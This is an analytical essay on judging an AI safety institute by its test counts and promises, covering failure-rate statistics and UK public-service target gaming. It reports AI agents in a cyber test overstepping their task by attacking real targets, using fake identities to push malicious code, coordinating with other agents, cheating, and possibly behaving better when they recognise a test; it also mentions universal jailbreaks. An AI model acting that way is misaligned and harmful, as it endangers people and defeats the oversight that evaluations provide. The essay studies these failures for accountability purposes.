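On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) reported the reversal the next day and described it as a softer stance on international safety work. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the reversal followed private lobbying by Narayan and covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

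Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days for the interruption is the time between the Politico report and the Telegraph's. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, with at least five weeks between its release and the news that AISI could have access again.

Press reports named five new models from the two companies that September. AISI tested one of them, and Anthropic reportedly withheld two. It is unclear whether AISI tested the other two, the GPT-6 models of 22 September, so it tested between 20% and 60% of the five before release. An MP would have had to work this out from newspapers, because the government will not confirm which models AISI has tested.

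A total could never have revealed the gap, however often AISI published it, because it counts only the models that AISI tested. Suppose one institute has tested all 31 of the models that matter, and another has tested 31 out of 32 and missed the most capable. Both would report 31. The second could also truthfully claim 97% coverage, which would reassure people even though the most capable model was untested.

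A list of tested models would be a great improvement, since anyone could compare it with the models on sale. But it would not reveal a system that a company was using only internally. To reveal such systems, the institute would need to publish a list of the models it knew about and had not tested, or at least give that list to someone who could check it. Since access is voluntary, the institute would often not be at fault for gaps in its testing.

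The missing model, Mythos 5.1, may also have been less of a threat than its power suggests, because Anthropic released it only to organisations it had checked, so a criminal could not simply sign up for it. The White House wanted American agencies to test new models, so another government may have tested a model that AISI hasn't. But British ministers lost the ability to find out for themselves how dangerous the model was.

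People can reasonably disagree about which models to count when measuring an institute's coverage. AISI can download open-weight models without asking anyone, because their weights are public. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute could test many such models and still miss the newest closed ones. By contrast, TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that the review US officials were planning in August would cover only closed models. If an institute doesn't decide in advance which models count, it can later raise its coverage figure by excluding the ones it missed.

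### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the institute did get the model, tested it hard and caught any cheating. Its staff sent the model 300 requests it should refuse, and it refused them all. How dangerous could the model still be?

Let p be the model's true failure rate, the share of such requests that it would answer. The chance that it refuses any one request is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on another, the chance that it refuses all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the luckier the model would have to be to produce a clean record. Statisticians conventionally look for the value of p at which that much luck would turn up only 5% of the time:

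(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three divided by n, which is 1% for 300 trials. This is called the rule of three.

The 95% means only that if the true failure rate were higher than 1%, a clean run of 300 would happen less than one time in twenty. It isn't the probability that the model is safe, or even that its failure rate is below 1%, because those probabilities would also depend on what else the testers knew about the model.

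A rate of 1% can mean many successes when a model has a large number of users. If people make a million real attempts to misuse it, 10,000 would succeed at that rate. The 300 clean runs are compatible with any number of successes from zero to 10,000.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Room for failures in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
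| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

How much testing is enough depends on how serious the harm is. A few thousand runs without a failure might be plenty for a model that should not write insulting poems. If a model helps with a biological weapon even once in a million attempts, that could be too often, and the institute would need 3 million runs without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate that low.

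The bound is also the best case, because it holds only if the trials are independent and representative of what will happen outside testing. Trials are often not independent. If the 300 runs are five attempts at each of 60 requests, and the model nearly always treats the same request the same way, the institute has learned little more than it would from 60 runs. The bound would then be nearer 5% than 1%, and at 5% there could be as many as 50,000 failures in a million attempts.

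Attackers deliberately break the assumption of representativeness. They search for a wording that works instead of picking requests at random from the kind the institute tried, then reuse it and may share it. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These jailbreaks get around a model's safeguards across many different requests. With such a jailbreak, the failure rate could be close to 100%, even if the model has refused 300 ordinary requests in a row. Testers can search for jailbreaks themselves, as AISI does, but if they find none, they cannot use the rule of three to estimate how likely a more patient attacker is to succeed.

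The model can change as well. When AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, the newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. Anyone relying on the older checkpoint's results would have underestimated a model with the same name. Users can also change open-weight models themselves. AISI studied protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. It found that this was an effective safeguard but might not withstand further training intended to restore the dangerous knowledge.

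Finally, a model may behave differently because it has recognised the test. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Despite precautions, the agent worked out that it was at AISI and inferred the identity of one of its operators. A model that can do this could, in principle, behave better during a test than it would elsewhere. Extra runs would not solve this problem, because they would all take place under the same conditions.

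Nobody knows how much models change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests after the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models knowing they were being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. If the developer and the state evaluator cannot agree on why a model passed, a legislator shouldn't take the pass as proof that the model is safe.

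### What a test can prove

Testing is still useful, because a dangerous result is much easier to interpret than a clean one. A single success is enough to show that a model can do something. When GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish, that result established the capability without the need for 300 runs.

In the Mythos 5 incident, AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. Those nine runs disproved any claim that the model always stays within its task. But even if all 43 runs had been clean, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 7% on the failure rate, so AISI could not have ruled out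 tens of thousands of failures in a million attempts.

AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. Nine out of 43 is about 21%, but that rate applies to those conditions and does not show how often the public would see the same behaviour. Testers also have to check that an apparent success was genuine, because models often cheat.

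In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated. A developer might therefore object, with some justification, that the model misbehaved only because it believed it was in a simulation. But the reasons it gave for this belief were invalid, and it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommended that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

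A model that wrongly concludes that real people are simulated can hurt them just as badly as one that means to. So if a model suspects it is being tested, that weakens a good result more than a bad one. The model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test, whereas the people Mythos 5 targeted in the original exercise were real whatever it believed about them.

Legislators would learn more from the number of tests in which staff found something dangerous, and from what they found, than from the total number of tests. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A count of models tested adds one for Astra, just as it would for a model in which AISI had found nothing.

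## What it means to report that commitments were met

Governments also report how many of their commitments they have met. This sounds closer to accountability than a count of tests, because a government can fail to meet a commitment. But a claim that officials met nine out of ten commitments depends on who wrote them and who decided which were met.

Here is a year's scorecard for an invented institute.

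| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Publish an annual review | Met |
| Hire 20 more technical staff | Met |
| Open a second office | Met |
| Host a conference for other institutes | Met |
| Release a new testing tool | Met |
| Sign an agreement with another country | Met |
| Brief the minister every quarter | Met |
| Update the guidance on its website | Met |
| Begin a review of its own security | Met |
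| Test every leading model before release | Not met |

The institute could truthfully tell legislators that it had kept 90% of its promises. Legislators would learn more from the last line alone, because a new office counts as much toward the percentage as testing the models that might be dangerous.

The score also depends on how the promises are worded. The institute met its promise to begin a security review as soon as someone held the first meeting. It also promised to test "every leading model", but nobody has said which models are leading. If there were eight and the institute tested seven, a strict judge would call the promise broken, while a lenient one might give seven-eighths of a point, which would raise the total to about 99%. If managers had dropped the promise in the spring, when they saw that a developer was going to refuse access, they could have reported nine out of nine for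 the same year's work.

Weighting the promises by importance would help, but managers would have an obvious interest in choosing the weights. It would be simpler for the institute to publish the original list in its original wording, with the broken promises at the top.

### Launched, designated or announced

The AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, is the British government's main list of promises on AI. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, drew up its 50 recommendations, and the government agreed to 48 in full and two in part. Some are precise, such as expanding the computing power available to public researchers at least twentyfold by 2030. Others are much looser, such as continuing to support AISI, which the government could claim to have done with almost any budget.

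In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT told Parliament that it had made "significant progress against the commitments" in the plan. It listed five AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres, as a key achievement. Kendall wrote in her statement that the government had "launched" the five zones. Mian wrote that the first zones "have been designated", and the summary of performance credited the department with "announcing" them. All three words may be accurate, but to find out if the promise had been kept, an MP would have to ask whether any of the zones had a new data centre running.

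The summary does not include the number of the plan's commitments that DSIT had met. This at least avoids a misleading percentage, but a department can claim "significant progress" after almost any year, and nobody can disprove the claim.

### AISI's three promises

AISI made a more serious set of promises in August 2026, after the incident in its cyber testing. On 28 July its security staff had noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they contained the problem within about an hour, then found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions over the previous few days, in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge, who refused to approve it. AISI found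 no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing it.

AISI admitted its own part in this. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. In some runs, staff had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules.

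When the AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, it promised three changes, each aimed at one of these causes. On 1 October it announced that it had made all three. The last column lists the evidence a committee might reasonably ask for.

| What AISI promised | Who declared it done | What would show that the risk had fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls on internet access, with a justification each time staff allow it | AISI | Outside experts play a hostile agent and fail to reach the internet |
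| Live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task | AISI | The monitoring catches planted violations within minutes |
| Redesigned tests, with checks that agents can solve each task as intended | AISI | An independent tester solves a sample of the tasks within the rules |

AISI's promises are better than most of those on the invented scorecard because they follow from an explanation of what went wrong. But in its August public summary, AISI set no dates, no standard for the changes to meet, and no conditions for restarting the paused tests. In October, it said it had committed to making the three changes before resuming, which is a stronger promise than the summary contained.

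AISI's heading for the redesign, "Reassessing evaluation design", was also loosely worded, because staff can finish a reassessment without changing anything. The extra checks on tasks that AISI listed under that heading are much easier for an outsider to verify.

AISI itself judged that it had met its commitments. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, which is reassuring, but it helped make the changes and so is not an independent judge of them. Anthropic wrote later in October that internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. That fits AISI's account, though Anthropic may have been relying on what AISI had told it.

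In August, AISI also wrote that it intended to have the non-profit evaluator METR carry out an independent review, and that the two were still deciding its scope. METR does not appear to have published a review by early December. Such a review would be better evidence of whether the changes worked than anything AISI could publish about itself.

The number of promises also depends on whether work such as the planned review is counted. In its August report, AISI mentioned three other pieces of work: METR's review, an analysis of why the agents had behaved as they did, and an audit of past evaluations for similar behaviour that staff might have missed. On 23 October, AISI published an investigation of the models' behaviour. So "three out of three" is accurate for the changes AISI promised to make, but a committee that counted everything would start from six and still need to ask about the review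 and the audit.

AISI described the work so far as a first phase, said it could resume "most" of its testing, and set out what remained to be done. A minister could easily shorten this to "all commitments met", much as ministers repeated AISI's model count but left out its warnings.

### Whether the risk had fallen

The July figures provide a baseline for judging the changes. Agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If that rate still applied and the runs were independent, the chance of 35 clean runs in a row would be

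(1 − 0.082)³⁵ ≈ 0.05

So AISI would need only about 35 clean runs of the same exercise to have reasonable evidence that something had improved, but far more to show that the rate was close to zero.

The July runs were not fully independent, though. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used these messages. A single agent's behaviour may account for several of the ten bad runs, so 8% is an unreliable baseline.

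AISI could keep all three promises while the danger it was set up to study got worse. An agent that cannot reach the internet cannot harm strangers on it, however badly it behaves. A record with no incidents under the new controls would show that AISI's tests had become safer for the public, but it would be little evidence about the models, which may be as willing to attack as before. Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra both attacked in the later simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues and AISI.

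AISI made promises about its own testing, so it would be unfair to say it broke them just because models still misbehave. AISI (2026) itself set a suitable standard in its October post on the investigation by requiring test environments to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. People can check this without waiting for a model to misbehave, by attacking the test environment themselves and recording how far they get.

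The new controls may also make the tests less accurate. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, and a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. AISI said it wanted to keep its tests realistic while limiting what agents could reach. A committee should therefore check the quality of the tests as well as their safety, perhaps by asking how the same model scored before and after the changes.

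### Promises made by companies

Companies make promises about AI safety too, and state evaluators depend on several of them, including promises of early access. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The promise was unusually easy to check because it had a deadline and required a public document.

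METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025). Four companies had joined the original 16 signatories since Seoul, so 12 of 20 had kept the promise to publish one. Two of the 12 were newcomers, so 10 of the original 16 had kept it. The two rates are close only because the newcomers kept the promise at about the same rate as the others.

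One of the 12 frameworks, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was a draft. xAI promised to revise it within three months, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May 2025 that xAI had missed the deadline. Anyone reporting whether commitments were met has to decide if a draft counts, and a tally of published documents doesn't show that decision. Such a tally also counts a vague framework the same as a demanding one.

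Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies in more detail in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Their rubric covered eight promises that companies had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, and they marked each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

An average, like a tally, hides how well companies kept the promises that matter most. On protecting model weights from theft, the companies averaged 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the other five averaged about 54%. Weight security is arguably one of the most important of the eight promises, because a thief who obtains a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

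Wang and colleagues measured what outsiders could confirm, which is a fair test of a public promise. But a zero in this scoring does not prove that a company broke its promise. The company may protect its weights well and publish nothing about how, and some secrecy about security is sensible.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, instead asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies' safety practices using 33 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. A company can easily score 100% for keeping its commitments if it promises very little, but promising less would not improve its grade in the Index. The drawback is that the grades depend on the panel's view of good practice, which a company can reasonably say it never agreed to.

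### Deadlines at the White House

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of voluntary promises. The accord, described in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) for the Center for AI Safety, has four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reported that the accord was "morally binding" and left room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

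The accord had no deadlines for its first nine weeks, so no company could be late. That changed on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. There is no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

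Six companies have each committed to two tasks by the end of the year, for a total of 12 commitments. In January the White House could announce that the companies had met all 12 before any of the new auditors had examined a model. A company could also meet one of its two commitments by renaming an existing safety team. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, Congress would need to know what those auditors may see and whether they can publish what they find.

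Even so, the deadlines are an improvement. On 1 January a reporter or a member of Congress can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that can't will have broken a promise it made to the president. Embarrassment is a weak penalty, but a count of evaluations can't bring about even that, because nobody has promised Parliament that AISI will test any particular number of models. AISI could test half as many next year without breaking its word.

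AISI could take on a similar duty by agreeing a date for METR's review and promising to publish whatever METR finds. MPs would not need to understand the technical details to notice if the date passed without a review.

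## What happened when UK public services were run by targets

There is a long record of how British hospitals, ambulance crews, police forces and inspectors responded to numerical targets. In several of these services, the work improved while some staff manipulated the figures. There is no record of how AISI's staff would respond to a target for evaluations.

### Stars and sackings

Tony Blair's Labour government took office in 1997 and attached performance targets to departments' budgets the following year. In 2001 it set up a unit that worked directly for the prime minister and tracked the most important targets. The system was particularly harsh in England's National Health Service (NHS). From 2001 hospital trusts, the local bodies that run NHS hospitals, received a public rating of zero to three stars each year. Ambulance trusts were added in 2002 and every other kind of trust in 2003.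 The last ratings, published in 2005, covered about 600 organisations.

About 50 targets and indicators fed into each trust's star rating, but a few "key targets", mostly about waiting times, mattered far more than the rest. A trust that did badly enough on those got no stars, and its chief executive might lose the job. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) recounts that 12 hospitals got no stars in the first year. The health secretary called them the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the Sun, which then sold over 3 million copies a day, ran a two-page spread on the bosses of nine zero-rated hospitals. Nurses at one zero-rated hospital asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they went out in uniform. Trusts with three stars got public praise and more freedom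 from central oversight.

Before England introduced the ratings, a hospital with a long waiting list could often expect extra money to clear it, so a failing hospital could receive more than a successful one. Under the ratings, England ranked hospitals publicly and could sack managers who missed waiting-time targets, an approach academics nicknamed "targets and terror". Wales and Scotland also set waiting-time targets, but they did not rank hospitals publicly or sack managers for missing them.

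### Two assumptions and three kinds of gaming

Gwyn Bevan, a professor of management science at the London School of Economics, had worked on the star ratings at the Commission for Health Improvement, which was then the NHS inspectorate. He and Christopher Hood, a professor of government at Oxford, argued in *What's measured is what matters* (2006) that government by targets depends on two assumptions.

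The first assumption is that the part of the work that officials measure can stand for the whole. Hospitals can measure waiting times fairly well. They can also measure death rates, but a high rate may mean only that a hospital treats sicker patients. They had no usable data on the clinical quality of most care. A government that judges hospitals on waiting times is assuming that everything else either improves along with them or does not matter much. The star ratings did not reliably reflect the quality of care. One study found no relationship between a trust's stars and the quality of its adult critical care. The high death rate among children who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1990s was one of the worst scandals in NHS history, yet even that would not have lowered the hospital's star rating.

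The second assumption is that measurement errors and gaming are too small to matter. Gaming means improving the reported number without improving what it stands for, or while making that worse. How much gaming occurs depends on who runs the services. Bevan and Hood distinguished "saints", who report their own failures, from "honest triers", who don't volunteer bad news but don't manipulate the data. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" do not share the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. A target system can survive a few reactive gamers and rational maniacs, but honest managers may see less scrupulous colleagues earn better star ratings, realize that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, and start gaming too.

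Bevan and Hood took their three kinds of gaming from the Soviet Union, which ran its factories by targets for some 60 years. Soviet planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a director who beat the plan by a wide margin could expect a much harder target the next year. There was a saying that a wise director fulfilled 105% of the plan but never 125%. Economists call this a ratchet effect, and researchers found it in NHS cost targets in the 1990s.

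A single pass mark creates a threshold effect. Organisations below the mark try harder, but those above it gain nothing by staying above it and may do worse, so results cluster around the mark. Governments can reduce this effect by basing each organisation's target on its own past results, but that makes the ratchet effect worse.

Output distortion, the third kind, means hitting the target by neglecting something nobody measures. Soviet factories were notorious for meeting their production targets with shoddy goods.

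### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

English ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The target seemed excellent because speed matters when someone's heart has stopped, and response times look easy to measure. The NHS inspectorate cited evidence that meeting the target could save as many as 1,800 lives a year among people under 75. Trusts were supposed to meet it by March 2001, but few did until it counted towards their star ratings.

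| Year | Trusts reaching 75% of category A calls in 8 minutes | Trusts reaching 75% of less urgent calls in 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | 3 | 1 |
| 2001–02 | 13 | 1 |
| 2002–03 | 17 | 1 |
| 2003–04 | 22 | 1 |
| 2004–05 | 26 | 1 |

These figures, from Bevan and Hamblin, cover 32 trusts in the first year and 31 after that. The ratings took no account of how many less urgent calls a trust reached in eight minutes, and that figure did not change. This may simply reflect sensible priorities, since crews should reach the most urgent calls first. But the ratings also included a slower standard for less urgent calls, which carried less weight than the key targets. The number of trusts meeting this slower standard fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 two years later.

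Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement then found that staff at one ambulance trust had been "correcting" response times of just over eight minutes to just under. The commission went back to the data for every trust in England to see how common this was. Without tampering, a graph of response times slopes down unevenly past eight minutes, with no sudden drop. Where a graph did drop suddenly, the analysts fitted a trend to the calls answered in seven to eight minutes, used it to predict how many should have been answered in eight to nine, and compared that with the number recorded. In most of the suspicious cases, the gap was too large to be explained by chance.

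About a third of trusts had made such corrections. One had a large spike at exactly eight minutes. Another had a spike at every minute because staff were entering many times by hand and rounding them, which was innocent even though the pattern looked worse.

The commission estimated that even the most dramatic corrections had raised a trust's performance by at most 6%, while performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. So ambulances really were arriving faster, although this check could detect only one kind of gaming. Each trust decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues reclassified calls according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, though inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. There were also allegations that trusts had moved ambulances from the countryside into towns,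 where crews could reach more people in eight minutes. Staff commonly told inspectors that a response counted as a failure if they arrived a second late, even if they saved the patient.

Publishing these findings did not stop the practice. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, auditors found that six of the 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. At the Wiltshire trust, control room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls in 16 months. The Commission for Health Improvement had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier. The trust's leadership had changed at least twice since then, so it is hard to blame the practice on a few dishonest managers.

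### Emergency departments and the four-hour limit

Hospitals in England also had to deal with patients in their emergency departments within four hours. In 2002, 23% of patients spent longer than that. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3% did, even though more people were using the departments. The National Audit Office found that patients were more satisfied as a result of the shorter times.

Hospitals achieved some of this by methods that did patients little good. Bevan and Hood collected evidence that departures bunched just before the four-hour mark and that hospitals had drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring waiting times. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours of arriving inside, which prevented those ambulances from answering other calls. A separate target gave hospitals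 12 hours to find a bed for each emergency admission, and at one trust staff put trolleys in a hallway and called them beds.

Patient surveys offer a check that hospitals could not easily manipulate. In 2004–05, 77% of patients said they had spent less than four hours in A&E, while the official figure was 96%. The gap suggests that the official figure was too high, although patients may also have misremembered how long they waited. But the survey figure had risen from 69% in 2002–03, which suggests that some of the improvement was real.

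The four-hour limit remained after the star ratings ended, as did the pressure to meet it. In 2010 the government lowered the share of patients who had to be within the limit from 98% to 95%. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed the 95% target in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, roughly twice what it earned from treating the average patient.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, tried to find out how the four-hour target affected patients. They had no usable data from before the target and no English hospitals without it to compare. They therefore estimated what the pattern of waiting times would have been without the target and compared it with the real pattern, which had a very large spike at four hours. Patients affected by the target left the department 21 minutes sooner on average. Those who would have stayed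 more than four hours, but whom staff moved out within the limit, left 59 minutes sooner.

Doctors had also admitted more patients to hospital wards. These extra patients received hardly any treatment there, so doctors were probably gaming the target by admitting them just to stop the clock. The admissions helped to raise what the government paid hospitals for inpatient care by about 5%. Yet among patients affected by the target, deaths within 30 days fell by 14%. After a year the reduction was 3%, which is still large.

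Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have saved those lives, so Gruber and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. The target's effect on waiting times differed with the severity of patients' conditions, while its effect on admissions was similar. When they compared patients who arrived when the wards were full with those who arrived when they were quiet, the effect on admissions differed and the effect on waiting times was similar. The fall in deaths varied with severity but hardly at all with crowding, which suggests that the shorter waits were responsible. This conclusion depends on hospitals not having picked healthier patients to hurry through. The researchers found little sign of such selection in the patients' records, though they could check only what staff had written down.

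### Waiting lists in England, Scotland and Wales

The most impressive figures concern planned operations. In March 1998, 185,000 people in England had been waiting more than nine months to go into hospital. By March 2005 the official number was 41, according to Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*

The NAO reported in 2001 that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The Audit Commission, then the auditor of local NHS bodies, spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. After a later round of checks at 55 trusts, it concluded that the errors were too small to undermine the national trend.

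Eye services in Bristol met their waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The reported figures were accurate, but at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years because of the cancellations and delays.

Hospitals could also make people wait before the official wait began. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues of English hospital records from 2006 to 2009, after the star ratings had ended. Official waits fell drastically, but the total time patients spent waiting in hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer on tests and preparation before the hospital put them on the list. The government's target for December 2008 was harder to get round this way because it measured the wait from the family doctor's referral.

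Because the figures could be manipulated in so many ways, the best evidence that waits really fell comes from comparing England with the rest of the UK. The UK's four health services had similar structures and all received more money in these years, but only England had star ratings. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had officially been waiting more than 12 months for planned treatment, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

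Scotland counted its waiting patients differently, so a direct comparison with England is risky. Propper and colleagues (2008) used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in each country instead of the level. Suppose the share of patients waiting over six months had fallen by ten percentage points in England and three in Scotland. They would attribute the seven-point difference to the English regime. This works only if waits in the two countries would otherwise have moved together. The size of the effect depended on whether they used published or unpublished data, but the English regime reduced long waits in every case. According to a seminar summary by the Office of Health Economics (2016), the effect was six or seven percentage points for waits over six months, and a follow-up study found no loss of quality, as measured by deaths and readmissions.

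The ambulance figures support the same conclusion. England met the eight-minute target on average from 2003, while no other part of the UK reached 60% of category A calls within eight minutes. The "corrections" raised the results of the worst English trusts by at most 6%, so they cannot explain a gap of over 15 points. When the Welsh ambulance service missed its target, the Welsh government lowered it to 65% and then to 60%, but the service missed both.

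After 2003, waits also fell sharply in Wales and Northern Ireland. Bevan and Hood suggested that England's naming and shaming had put pressure on the other services. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* reports that Scotland eventually matched England by holding its hospitals to their targets more firmly.

It is less clear which part of the regime produced the effect, because chief executives feared for both their jobs and their reputations. An American experiment that Bevan and Hamblin describe suggests that concern for reputation alone can be powerful. Researchers in Wisconsin publicised a ranking of one group of hospitals, gave a second group its results in private, and gave a third nothing. The publicly ranked hospitals did significantly more to improve than either of the other groups, although poor scores did not lose them any patients.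 The British government evidently still believes in public rankings, since it began publishing league tables of English NHS trusts in September 2025.

### Police crime figures

Police forces had more opportunity to game their figures than hospitals did. Officers decide whether and how to record a reported burglary, so a force can lower its crime figures by recording less crime, without preventing any. The LSE summary of Bevan's research uses policing as its example of a service where targets can only be proxies for what matters, and where pressure to meet them can make the service worse.

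In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its quality mark, the National Statistics designation, from police recorded crime statistics in England and Wales. Serving and former officers had told a Commons committee that colleagues were manipulating the figures. That November the police inspectorate reported that forces were failing to record about 19% of the crimes that people reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33% for violent offences and 26% for sexual offences.

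Targets were only part of the reason police under-recorded crime. Officers told inspectors that pressure to perform had distorted their decisions, but they also blamed heavy workloads, poor supervision and ignorance of the recording rules. The home secretary had scrapped the last national police target in 2010, although many forces kept targets of their own. Statisticians had become suspicious partly because recorded crime was falling faster than suggested by a large household survey that asks people about the crimes they have suffered.

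### Inspectors who count inspections

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals, family doctors and care homes in England, was recently in a position close to that of an AI testing institute required to complete a set number of evaluations. RWK Goodman's *CQC inspection numbers* (2026), an article by a lawyer who specialises in care regulation, reports that CQC assessed 15,757 services in 2019 but only 3,253 in 2024. In April 2025 CQC set itself a target of 9,000 assessments by the end of September 2026. That is 500 a month, or 38% of its 2019 rate.

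CQC said in *Our August update on what we're doing to improve* (2025) that it had published its targets so that the public and care providers could hold it to account. In February 2026 it told the Commons Health and Social Care Committee, in its *Quarterly update* (2026), that it had published 5,401 assessments by the middle of that month and was on course to meet its target.

A month earlier, RWK Goodman had counted 4,337 published reports, which put CQC behind schedule. For both figures to be right, CQC would have had to publish over 1,000 assessments in 33 days, about twice the rate it needed. It may have done so, or CQC and RWK Goodman may have counted different things, but committee members could not have told which from the letter.

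In May, four months before the deadline for its target of 9,000 assessments, CQC (2026) announced a more targeted kind of assessment called "Return to Good", to start in June. It was for adult care services that had a good rating in every category, a registered manager, no enforcement action against them and no sign of significant risk in CQC's data. CQC expected it to "help us increase assessment activity". The Care Home Environment's *CQC to introduce 'Return to Good' assessments for care homes* described it as part of the drive to reach 9,000. CQC later announced that it had passed the target ahead of the deadline.

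None of this proves that CQC was gaming its target. The homes had to have ratings more than six years old, which are not much use to a family choosing a home, and many might otherwise have had no visit at all. CQC would also switch to its usual method if concerns came up while planning an inspection. But an inspectorate that cared only about its total would have introduced something very similar, because a light check on a home that is probably fine adds as much to the total as a full inspection of a failing hospital.

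CQC's ratings from 2025 suggest that inspectors were not picking easy homes to raise their numbers. If they had been, they should have found fewer bad ones. Inspectors gave the lowest rating, inadequate, to 3.2% of the care homes and home care services they assessed in the first three months of that year, before the target, and to 7.1% of a larger number in the last three months. Figures like these make a rising count believable, though these predate "Return to Good".

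Even so, the total did not show how many care homes had gone without a recent full inspection, and CQC could meet its target without visiting any of them. On 1 March 2026, days after CQC told MPs it was on track, 5,429 of England's 13,475 care homes had not had a full inspection for five years (Eichler, 2026, *Five thousand care homes uninspected for five years, analysis reveals*).

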